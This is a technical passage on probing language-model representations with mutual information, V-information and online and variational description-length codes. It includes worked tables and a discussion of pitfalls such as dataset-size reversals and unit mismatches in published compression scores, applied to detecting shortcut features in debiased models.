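Control tasks and random baselines both suggest keeping the probe small. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the reverse. In their view, to ask how much a representation encodes about a property is to ask for the mutual information between the two, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $P$:

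$$I(P;R) = H(P) - H(P \mid R) \;\geq\; H(P) - H_q(P \mid R)$$

$H(P)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, $H(P \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left once the representation is known, and $H_q(P \mid R)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of a probe $q$. No probe's expected loss can be lower than $H(P \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on how much information the representation holds about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For example, if two classes are balanced, $H(P)$ is 1 bit, and a linear probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the representation holds at least 0.7 bits about the property. If an MLP reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, the representation holds at least 0.8 bits. The linear probe's figure was an underestimate, and on this view there is no reason to prefer it.

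Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their own argument, a representation can hold exactly as much information about a property as the sentence it encodes. It can't hold more because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no computation on an input can increase its information about anything else. It also can't hold less if the encoder gives every distinct input a distinct vector, as they assume BERT does.

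A rule computes the shortcut feature, overlap, from the text, so the text determines overlap completely and carries the full 1 bit of information about it. Any encoder that maps different inputs to different representations preserves that bit, whether the encoder is random, pretrained, fine-tuned or debiased. Mutual information therefore cannot be used to distinguish a debiased model from a biased one.

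Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that something other than mutual information was driving the probe scores. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In six of eleven languages, their probes recovered no more about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText. Perfect probes would have recovered at least as much from BERT, because its vectors determine the word and hence the fastText vector. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to limited training data and conclude that the field should define ease of extraction rigorously.

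Hewitt and Liang had made nearly the same observation, that an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information, and took it as a reason to restrict probes. The two sides disagree mainly about the purpose of the measurement, but they also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, and they suspect it combined separate cues into a category of its own. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more accurate probe is still less misleading overall, and ask why a measure should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

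For debiasing, the question is closer to Hewitt and Liang's. Assuming the shortcut is somewhere in the activations, could a simple classifier placed on top use it?

### Information available to a family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give that question a precise form. They start from $H_V$, the same lowest expected loss within a family of probes that conditional probing uses, and require only that the family includes the option of ignoring the input. V-information is the reduction in this loss that the representation brings:

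$$H_V(P \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](P)\big]$$

$$I_V(R \to P) = H_V(P \mid \varnothing) - H_V(P \mid R)$$

Here $f[R](P)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct value of the property, and $\varnothing$ means that the probe receives no representation. V-information equals ordinary mutual information if $V$ contains every possible function, and is the information available to a linear probe if $V$ contains only linear classifiers.

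Training can raise linear V-information without changing mutual information. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property holds when they are equal. Together the numbers determine the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Linear V-information is 0, because a weight on either number pushes the prediction the wrong way as often as the right way. An MLP can combine the two numbers and recover the full bit. If training then adds a third number, the product $ab$, mutual information stays at 1 bit but linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

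Computation can thus create V-information, although the data-processing inequality means it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains everything in the plain text, but a reader learns far more from the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to neural representations. A property may be fully present in a representation, but in such a nonlinear form that a restricted probe can make little use of it. On this account, debiasing can make a shortcut easier to read just by rearranging information already in the input.

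V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ examples is off by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise in a sample of that size. Both terms typically halve when the data quadruple. A richer family has a larger first term, so the bound favours small probes for a purely statistical reason. As a margin of error it is loose. With 18,542 pairs, $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.18 nats, a quarter of the 0.69 nats (1 bit) at stake.

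V-information is defined by the best probe in the family, however much data it takes to find that probe. If an encoder shrinks the number that carries the shortcut to a thousandth of its size, a linear probe can make up for it with a weight a thousand times larger, so linear V-information stays the same. But a probe trained for a limited time on limited data might do much worse.

### Choosing a probe and reading a null result

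Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective without tuning, so a linear probe is a sensible default. They allow for an MLP when the property is complex, if its size or regularisation keeps selectivity high. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) object to equating "linear" with "easy to extract". Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the representation. A linear probe was enough for random representations, but BERT's representations sometimes needed an MLP. Linear probes could also overfit. Immer and colleagues therefore choose a probe for each representation by Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a probe family gives to the observed labels when averaged over the family's possible weights.

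One reason to commit to a linear probe before testing a debiased model is that BERT's usual output layer is also linear. A linear probe on the vector that layer receives can therefore use the same information as a new output layer could. This reason doesn't apply at a middle layer, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and may be able to extract information that a linear probe cannot.

A probe's failure needs as careful an interpretation as its success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, advises against concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is absent, and recommends extra checks when only an MLP succeeds. A linear probe's failure shows at most that linear classifiers trained on that much data can't recover the property from this vector. In the two-number example above, a linear probe scores 50%, but an MLP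 can score 100%.

A failed MLP probe rules out more than a failed linear probe, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. An MLP with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function, so the failure may come from too little data or poor training. The failure is stronger evidence if the same MLP, trained on the same pairs, succeeds with another encoder. A probe counts as failing when it scores no higher than it does on a random encoder, which for overlap on MNLI is about 60%, not 50%. A debiased model at that level would still encode some information about the shortcut.

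## Computing compression with the online code

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two representations after very different amounts of training. Description length accounts for that difference. It is the number of bits needed to send the probing labels to someone who already has the representations, and it grows with both the errors a trained probe still makes and the effort of training it. Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured it for image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, and Voita and Titov applied the same codes to probes.

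### From probabilities to bits

Alice has $n$ representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In practice, researchers only compute the length of the message.

If the labels have $K$ possible values and Alice makes no use of the representations, she can give every value the same probability. This is the uniform code, and its length is

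$$L_{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K$$

For a yes-or-no property such as word overlap, $K = 2$ and each label costs one bit, so 10,000 labels cost 10,000 bits.

Alice can do better if she and Bob hold the same trained probe. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits: 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.014 bits at 0.99 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The whole message costs

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

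plus at most one bit. Here $x_i$ is a representation and $y_i$ its label. The sum is the cross-entropy loss that probes already minimise, added up over the examples and expressed in bits (most software uses natural logarithms, so the loss has to be divided by $\ln 2$). Confidence therefore counts: a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 sends 10,000 labels in about 145 bits, and one that gives them 0.6 needs about 7,370.

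Bob does not have the trained probe, however, and he cannot train it without the labels. Alice has to convey the probe as well, directly or indirectly, and the codelength should include the bits this takes. Otherwise, a large probe that had memorised random labels would seem to compress them perfectly. Including those bits removes the apparent saving. A counting argument by Blier and Ollivier implies that, for 10,000 coin flips, any code has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits.

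### The algorithm

The online code, also called the prequential code, conveys the probe without sending its weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends the first few labels with the uniform code, and both train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next block of labels, then both retrain on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this until she has sent every label. Bob can reproduce each probe exactly because he has the same data and seed.

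To compute the codelength, a researcher plays both parts:

1. Shuffle the probing dataset, and fix the probe, its training procedure and the seed.
2. Divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and double that figure five times, up to 3.2%. The remaining blocks end at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%.
3. Charge $\log_2 K$ bits for each label in the first block.
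4. Train a new probe on all the examples up to the end of the current block.
5. Measure that probe's loss, in bits, on the next block, and add it to the total.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the last block is done.
7. Divide the uniform codelength by the total.

With block ends $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

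$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

and the result of step 7 is the compression:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A compression of 1 means the probe did no better than uniform guessing. The value can fall below 1 if the probe is often confident and wrong. Some papers report the same information in other forms. Blier and Ollivier use the inverse ratio, so lower is better. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) reports the average number of bits per label.

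The uniform code is a fair baseline only when the classes are balanced, because otherwise a probe can compress the labels by learning only the class frequencies. If one pair in ten had the property, such a probe would need 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1, without using any information from the representation.

Each block is about as large as all the earlier ones together, which limits the computation needed. With 10,000 labels, the ten training sets contain 10,005 examples in total, about as many as one ordinary training run uses in a single pass. Coding one label at a time would take 9,999 training runs on nearly 50 million examples in total. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for growing blocks: loss usually falls roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data, so it changes quickly at first and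 slowly later. Coding in blocks makes the code somewhat longer than coding label by label, because the last label in a block is coded with a probe trained only on the data before that block.

The rule for stopping training and the order of the examples can both bias the result. The stopping rule may use the labels sent so far, or a validation set that both parties already hold, but not the block Alice is about to send, because Bob could not follow such a rule. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, recommend using the same example order for every model in a comparison, or averaging over several orders.

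### Two representations with the same final loss

Suppose that a researcher probes representations A and B for overlap on 10,000 balanced pairs. The numbers of bits per label are invented.

| Labels | Block size | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (uniform) | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 1.00 | 20 |
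| 41–80 | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.95 | 38 |
| 81–160 | 80 | 0.40 | 32 | 0.90 | 72 |
| 161–320 | 160 | 0.35 | 56 | 0.80 | 128 |
| 321–625 | 305 | 0.30 | 91.5 | 0.70 | 213.5 |
| 626–1,250 | 625 | 0.28 | 175 | 0.60 | 375 |
| 1,251–2,500 | 1,250 | 0.26 | 325 | 0.50 | 625 |
| 2,501–5,000 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 625 | 0.35 | 875 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1,250 | 0.25 | 1,250 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | **2,607.5** | | **3,616.5** |

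Compression is $10{,}000 / 2{,}607.5 = 3.84$ for A and $10{,}000 / 3{,}616.5 = 2.77$ for B. Both probes end at 0.25 bits per label, so their final losses are the same, and their accuracies probably are too. The codelengths differ by 1,009 bits because the probe needs far fewer examples to learn the property from A.

The last block holds half the labels, so it works like a large test set for a probe trained on the other half. It contributes 1,250 bits to each total, which is 48% of A's codelength and 35% of B's. B takes more than twice as many bits per label as A between labels 81 and 320, but all the labels up to 320 account for only 137 bits of the difference in codelength. The three blocks from label 626 to label 5,000 account for 750 bits. Compression is therefore most sensitive to whether a probe needs hundreds or thousands of examples. Two representations that needed 20 and 100 examples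 would have almost the same compression.

### Reading the cost of the probe

The online code has no separate part for the probe, but researchers can estimate what the probe cost by subtraction:

$$\text{model cost} = L_{\text{online}} - L_{\text{final}}$$

$L_{\text{final}}$ is the number of bits needed to send the same labels if Bob already had the probe trained on all the data. If that probe's loss is 0.25 bits per label, $L_{\text{final}}$ is 2,500 bits, and the model cost is 107.5 bits for A and 1,116.5 for B. B's model cost is about ten times A's, although its total codelength is only 39% longer. Marty and colleagues point out that on a graph of bits per label against the number of labels sent, the model cost is the area between the curve and the final loss.

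Voita and Titov relate the data part of the code to the mutual information between representations and labels, and the model part to ease of extraction. This matches a distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined. The model part also depends on how the probe learns. Shrinking the number in the representation that carries the shortcut leaves linear V-information unchanged, but it can lengthen the online code, because a probe with an ordinary learning rate may take much longer to learn a large enough weight.

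The number of bits attributed to the probe depends on which final loss the researcher subtracts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final model's loss on the training labels and call the result the prequential regret. Donoway and colleagues subtract its loss on held-out data and call the result the excess description length. The two can differ greatly if the probe overfits. Suppose that the final probes in the example had a loss of 0.25 bits on new pairs but 0.05 on the pairs they were trained on. The excess description lengths would still be 107.5 and 1,116.5 bits, but the regrets would be 2,107.5 and 3,116.5. The difference between A and B is 1,009 bits under both measures, but the ratio falls from about ten to about one and a half. The ratio can therefore be interpreted only if the researcher reports which loss they subtracted.

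The difference may also not measure the probe's description length at all, since every bit Alice sends encodes a label. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a model has learned from its data, gives two reasons why the estimate is not rigorous. Both codelengths are only upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. Even if a description of the estimated length exists, Bob may not be able to decode it in a reasonable time. The paper compared the estimate with one from a stricter code that takes two to ten times as long to compute. The simple estimate was typically several times larger, but the two correlated well, particularly among similar datasets.

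Yang and colleagues supply part of the missing proof. They show that expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly. A linear probe with a remaining loss of 0.25 bits per label does not meet that condition. Total codelength is safer for comparing encoders because it is the length of a message that Bob could decode. Model cost helps explain why one total is larger than another.

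### The variational code

Alice could also send the probe's weights first and then use the probe to send the labels, but at the usual 32 bits per weight, this would take more bits than the uniform code. A linear probe on BERT's 768 activations has 769 weights, counting the bias, so the weights alone would take 24,608 bits. The uniform code sends all 10,000 labels in 10,000 bits.

The variational code reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for those that need not be. The codelength is

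$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the code length of the probe, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. The second term is the code length of the labels, averaged over probes drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises their sum.

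For example, suppose a weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training leaves this distribution unchanged, the weight takes 0 bits to encode, and the probe can do without it. If training moves the mean to 1 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation further to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A probe's weights therefore take few bits to encode if the probe needs few of them and works without precise values for them.

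Voita and Titov used a prior that encourages training to remove whole neurons, so training also determines the size of each variational probe. The online code measures how much data a probe needs, while the variational code measures how complicated the probe has to be.

### Voita and Titov's experiments

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with random tags. On ELMo's layer 0, probes had been more accurate for the random tags. The training data had 950,028 labels, and the uniform code would need about 5,100 kbits (thousands of bits) to send them. In each cell below, the first number is for real tags and the second is for random tags.

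| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online codelength, kbits | Variational codelength, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the random tags take 302 kbits to send and the real tags take 173 kbits, because memorising a tag for each word takes a lot of data. The random tags still compress about 17-fold, because words recur and each keeps its tag. High compression alone therefore does not prove linguistic knowledge. Only the comparison between random and real tags is informative.

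The variational probes show the same contrast in size. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, or about two million connections. On layer 0, training on real tags left 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons, with about 17,000 connections. Training on random tags left 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 neurons, with about 127,000 connections. On layer 2, the hidden layers shrank to 75 and 41 neurons for real tags and to 308 and 481 for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had searched for a suitable probe size by hand, whereas here training determined the size.

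Voita and Titov then repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 neurons. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, all except the two with 50 neurons per layer, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The online codelength for real tags varied only from 163 to 173 kbits. For random tags it ranged from 275 to 438 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes. The ranking by codelength was stable in this experiment, but codelength can still depend heavily on the probe, so researchers should compare codelengths only between encoders probed in the same way.

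The accuracy ranking of the layers also changed with the random seed. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength than layer 2 with all five seeds.

Nobody has independently established which of the two layers encodes parts of speech better, so a stable answer could still be wrong. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores favoured layer 2. Random tags also take fewer bits to send from layer 1 (515 kbits) than from layer 2 (717 kbits), so word identity may again be helping the probe on layer 1. Codelength does not remove such clues, so a control task is still useful alongside it.

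In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. They used seven tasks, most of which involve labelling words or phrases. The table gives online codelengths in kbits for layer 0, which the two encoders share, and for layer 1 of each.

| Task | Layer 0 | Random, layer 1 | Trained, layer 1 | Accuracy, random / trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
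| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 95.7% / 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 77.6% / 86.4% |
| Grammatical relation | 175 | 106 | 74 | 90.3% / 94.0% |
| Type of named entity | 40 | 35 | 27 | 93.5% / 95.0% |
| Semantic role | 381 | 365 | 212 | 84.4% / 91.9% |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 90.7% / 92.9% |
| Relation between nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 69.1% / 75.2% |

The trained encoder's code is between 22% and 47% shorter on every task, while the gap in accuracy is sometimes only about two points. Part of this contrast comes from comparing accuracies instead of error rates. For parts of speech, the trained encoder shortens the code by 35%, but it also cuts the probe's error rate by about half, from 4.3% to 2.2%, so a researcher comparing error rates would also have seen the difference. The results on layer 0 are stronger evidence for codelength, because accuracy there ranked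 the two tasks in the wrong order.

### Choosing a code

Voita and Titov conclude that the online and variational codes agree, which is true for most of their comparisons but not for coreference. On layer 2, the online code is shorter for the trained encoder (55 kbits) than for the random one (65 kbits), but the variational code is slightly shorter for the random encoder (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8 kbits).

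Blier and Ollivier had found a much larger disagreement on images. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the variational code took 24.1 kbits and the online code took 4.10. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they took 89.0 and 45.3 kbits. The networks that gave the shortest variational codes were poor classifiers, with 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% for the best network under the online code. The two codes have nearly the same length for large datasets under strong assumptions, but neural networks do not usually satisfy those assumptions. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the disagreement. If so, a long variational code may reflect a poor approximation of the weights rather than a property of the representation.

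The online code is usually the better choice for comparing debiased models. It works with an ordinary probe and loss, and it measures approximately how quickly a new classifier could learn the shortcut from the encoder, which is the practical concern. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), which tried to remove information such as gender from text classifiers, also uses the online code. The variational code requires a different kind of probe and a new loss, and Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 epochs to give the pruning time to work. It is worth the extra work when the goal is to find out how small a classifier could read the property, or which parts of the representation it would need.

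The online code can be inefficient at the start because a probe with hundreds of weights can fit its first 10 or 20 examples perfectly and then make confident mistakes on the next block, which take more bits to encode than uniform guessing would. After 1,000 examples, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks was encoding new CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but its total code length didn't match the uniform code's until 5,000. In the example above, if the first three trained probes for A had used 3 bits per label, compression would have fallen from 3.84 to 3.60, even though those probes encoded only 70 of the 10,000 labels.

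Blier and Ollivier address this by letting Alice choose how many epochs to train the probe for each block and send Bob that choice too. She can also choose an untrained network, so early blocks that a trained probe would predict badly need few more bits than uniform guessing would. On CIFAR-10, this shortened the code from 45.3 to 34.9 kbits. For a small linear probe, stronger regularisation in the early blocks may be enough, as long as it is the same for every encoder in the comparison.

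## Where compression misleads

Compression depends on the representation, but also on the amount of probing data, the probe's training procedure and the compression formula. Any of these last three can create or hide a difference between two encoders.

### Rankings that change with dataset size

Suppose a probe learns overlap quickly from representation C but stops improving at a loss of 0.40 bits per label. It learns more slowly from representation D but ends at 0.10 bits. The loss on each block after the first comes from a probe trained on all the earlier labels.

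| Labels | C: bits per label | D: bits per label | C: compression so far | D: compression so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (uniform) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 201–400 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 401–800 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 1.24 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.19 | 1.53 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| 3,201–6,400 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.42 | 3.19 |
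| 6,401–12,800 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.46 | 4.84 |

A researcher would conclude that overlap is more extractable from C with 3,200 pairs, but from D with 6,400. The compression ranking also changes late. The probe on D is better from label 1,601 onwards, but D's early labels took so many bits to encode that its total stays higher than C's for another block.

An encoder that represents the task label could behave like C when the probe's target is overlap. The probe can quickly learn to predict overlap from the label, but only imperfectly, and more data cannot improve those predictions. A small probing dataset would then favour that encoder over one that represents overlap itself in a form that takes longer to learn.

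Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal on ELMo's part-of-speech task. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 labels, layer 0 had the longest code, at 92,403 nats, against 52,649 for layer 1 and 65,469 for layer 2.

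On very large datasets, compression no longer reflects the effort of learning. As the number of labels grows, the early blocks become a negligible share of the total codelength, and compression approaches $\log_2 K$ divided by the probe's final loss. Representations A and B in the previous section had compressions of 3.84 and 2.77 after 10,000 labels. If both probes stayed at 0.25 bits per label up to 100,000 labels, the compressions would be 3.98 and 3.83, although the codelengths would still differ by 1,009 bits.

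Researchers can detect either problem by plotting loss against the number of training labels. If the curves for two encoders cross, their ranking depends on the dataset size. Mendelson and Belinkov compare encoders on equal amounts of data within each task, but the size of their probing datasets varies between tasks, from 4,438 to 126,232 training pairs. Their ordinary MNLI model has a compression of 3.2 for both overlap and subsequence. Because these scores come from 18,542 and 5,432 pairs respectively, they do not show that the two properties are equally extractable.

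### Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed loss

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of a dataset size. Let $L(n)$ be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on $n$ labels. The **$\varepsilon$ sample complexity** is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target:

$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{n : L(n) \leq \varepsilon\}$$

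**Surplus description length** adds up the loss above the target along the way:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\big)$$

On a graph of expected loss against the amount of training data, sample complexity is the amount of data at which the curve reaches the target loss $\varepsilon$, and surplus description length is the area below the curve and above $\varepsilon$. If more data never increase the expected loss, neither measure changes once the probe has reached the target.

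With a target of 0.20 bits in the example above, D has a surplus description length of about 885 bits and needs at most 3,200 labels. C never reaches the target, so its surplus grows without limit. After 12,800 labels it is 2,650 bits, and a researcher can report only that the true value is higher. With a target of 0.50 bits, C has the smaller surplus and needs fewer labels, with 60 bits and 200 labels against 245 bits and 800 labels for D. The ranking still depends on how well a probe must do, but the researcher now states that choice openly.

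The measures also show when there is too little data to decide. With 461 labels, none of ELMo's three layers reached the target of 0.1 nats, so the result for each was "more than 461". With 474,838 labels available, layer 1 reached the target using about 238,000, layer 2 reached it using all of them, and layer 0 still did not reach it.

Whitney and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data, so that the target is attainable in principle. For a debiased model, a more direct choice would be the final probe loss on the ordinary fine-tuned model. Sample complexity would then be the number of labels a new classifier needs to match that loss when predicting the shortcut from the debiased encoder. This requires training probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, preferably with several random seeds. For ELMo, it took about an hour on one GPU.

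### Codes longer than uniform guessing

The online code can be longer than the uniform code even for a feature that the model eventually learns. Lovering and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers, with 200,000 yes-or-no labels, which the uniform code would send in 200 kbits. The online code took 242 kbits when the label was whether the sequence contained two equal neighbours (a compression of 0.83), and 398 kbits when it was whether the first number equalled the last (0.50). After training on all the data, the networks detected both features accurately on test sequences like those in training.

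Lovering and colleagues attribute the long codes to overfitting on the small early blocks. They trained the first network on only 200 sequences. But the overfitting probably continued into the larger blocks, because if every label after the first 25,000 had taken at most one bit, those first 25,000 would have needed almost nine bits each. They also trained all the weights in these networks, whereas a linear probe on a frozen encoder has far fewer to fit.

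Compression below 1 is a clear sign of early mistakes, but such mistakes can also lower compression without bringing it below 1. The loss for each block shows them directly, because the probe does worse than uniform guessing on any block where its loss exceeds $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Mendelson and Belinkov state that compression is always at least 1, but the online code does not guarantee this.

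A larger first block is the simplest remedy. Mendelson and Belinkov found the earliest stages of training unstable on their small datasets, so they ended the first block at 2% of the data instead of the 0.1% that Voita and Titov used. For subsequence on MNLI, this gave the first probe about 109 training pairs instead of 5.

The size of the first block also limits the compression score. Alice sends that block with the uniform code, so even a perfect probe cannot achieve a compression above 50 if the block is 2% of the data, or above 1,000 if it is 0.1%. In Lovering and colleagues' experiment, detecting whether a sequence contained the number 2 took only about 0.4 kbits, and the first block accounted for half of that. When a feature is this easy to detect, the size of the first block largely determines the score.

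### Dependence on the probe's training

Raising a probe's confidence shortens the code only up to a point. This table shows a probe that is right on 90% of balanced yes-or-no labels and assigns the same probability to every answer it gives.

| Probability given to the chosen answer | Bits per label | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

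The probe with probability 0.90 is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov stopped training each probe when its validation accuracy had not improved for four epochs. Accuracy can level off while the probabilities are still changing, so this rule may stop some probes while they are underconfident and others after they are overconfident. Stopping on validation loss would fit the codelength better.

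Whitney and colleagues rescaled every representation in their image experiments to zero mean and unit variance so that differences in activation scale would not affect the probe. This seems especially useful with debiased models, since debiasing may change the size of activations without changing what they encode.

The learning rate and regularisation also affect the result. Donoway and colleagues point out that training with a high learning rate may reach a lower final loss but take more bits to encode the early labels. Immer and colleagues found that even a linear probe on BERT, trained to predict German part-of-speech tags, fitted its training data much better than new data when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was weak.

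Even when the probes for every encoder are trained the same way, the training procedure may suit one encoder better than another. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison with several learning rates and strengths of weight decay. If the ranking changes, the difference may come from the probe. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) uses a compression code that combines the predictions of several probes and can switch between them as the data grow, so the score does not depend on a single probe.

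### Bits, nats and inverted ratios

Mendelson and Belinkov's compression scores for encoders with random weights look too high. Across their seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, compression for these encoders ranges from 1.37 to 1.48, but probe accuracy is only 55.8% to 64.9%. For overlap on MNLI, for example, compression is 1.4 and accuracy is 59.7%.

A calibrated probe that gets a share $e$ of yes-or-no labels wrong needs at least $2e$ bits per label. At 59.7% accuracy that is 0.81 bits, so compression could be at most 1.24. For negation on MNLI (3,246 test pairs), the random encoder's accuracy is 56.8%, so its compression could be at most 1.16, but the reported compression is 1.48.

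A mismatch of units would explain these scores. If the uniform codelength were in bits and the online codelength in nats, the unit that most software uses for the loss, a probe no better than chance would have a compression of

$$\frac{n \log_2 2}{n \ln 2} = \frac{1}{\ln 2} = 1.44$$

The random encoders' scores cluster around this value, both here and on six other yes-or-no tasks that test general linguistic properties, where the compressions are between 1.37 and 1.48. The paper writes the uniform codelength as $|D| \log K$ without giving the base of the logarithm, so the mismatch is an inference from the published numbers. Checking the released code, in the bias-probing repository of technion-cs-nlp, could confirm or refute it.

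This explanation does not account for every odd score. On a task that asks whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, the debiased models have an average compression of 1.67 and an average accuracy of 51.6%. Dividing the compression by 1.44 gives 1.16, but a calibrated probe with that accuracy could reach only 1.03. Mendelson and Belinkov measured accuracy with a final probe trained on all the data, whose predictions are not used to calculate the codelength, so a poor final training run could explain the remaining gap.

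If the inference is right, every compression in the paper is too large by the same factor. The highest overlap score on MNLI would fall from 4.9 to 3.4, and the ordinary fine-tuned model's from 3.2 to 2.2. The rankings and the correlations between compression and out-of-distribution accuracy would not change. But the baseline for "no information" would be 1.44 on the published scale instead of 1, so the random encoders would have shown almost no extractable overlap.

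Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, have a different problem with the formula. They probed several text encoders for gender, using 396,347 biographies, and print compression as

$$\frac{L_{\text{online}}}{L_{\text{unif}}}$$

By this formula, a higher value means a longer code and less extractable gender information. However, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret higher values as more gender information and conclude that the final layer encodes gender most strongly. The ratio is probably printed upside down. If they had computed it as printed, their conclusion would be reversed.

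Researchers can catch a unit error by training a probe on shuffled labels. Its compression should be about 1, or slightly less if it overfits, and a value near 1.44 indicates mixed units. To catch an inverted ratio, they can probe for something obviously present in the representation, which should give a compression well above 1.

### What can be compared across papers

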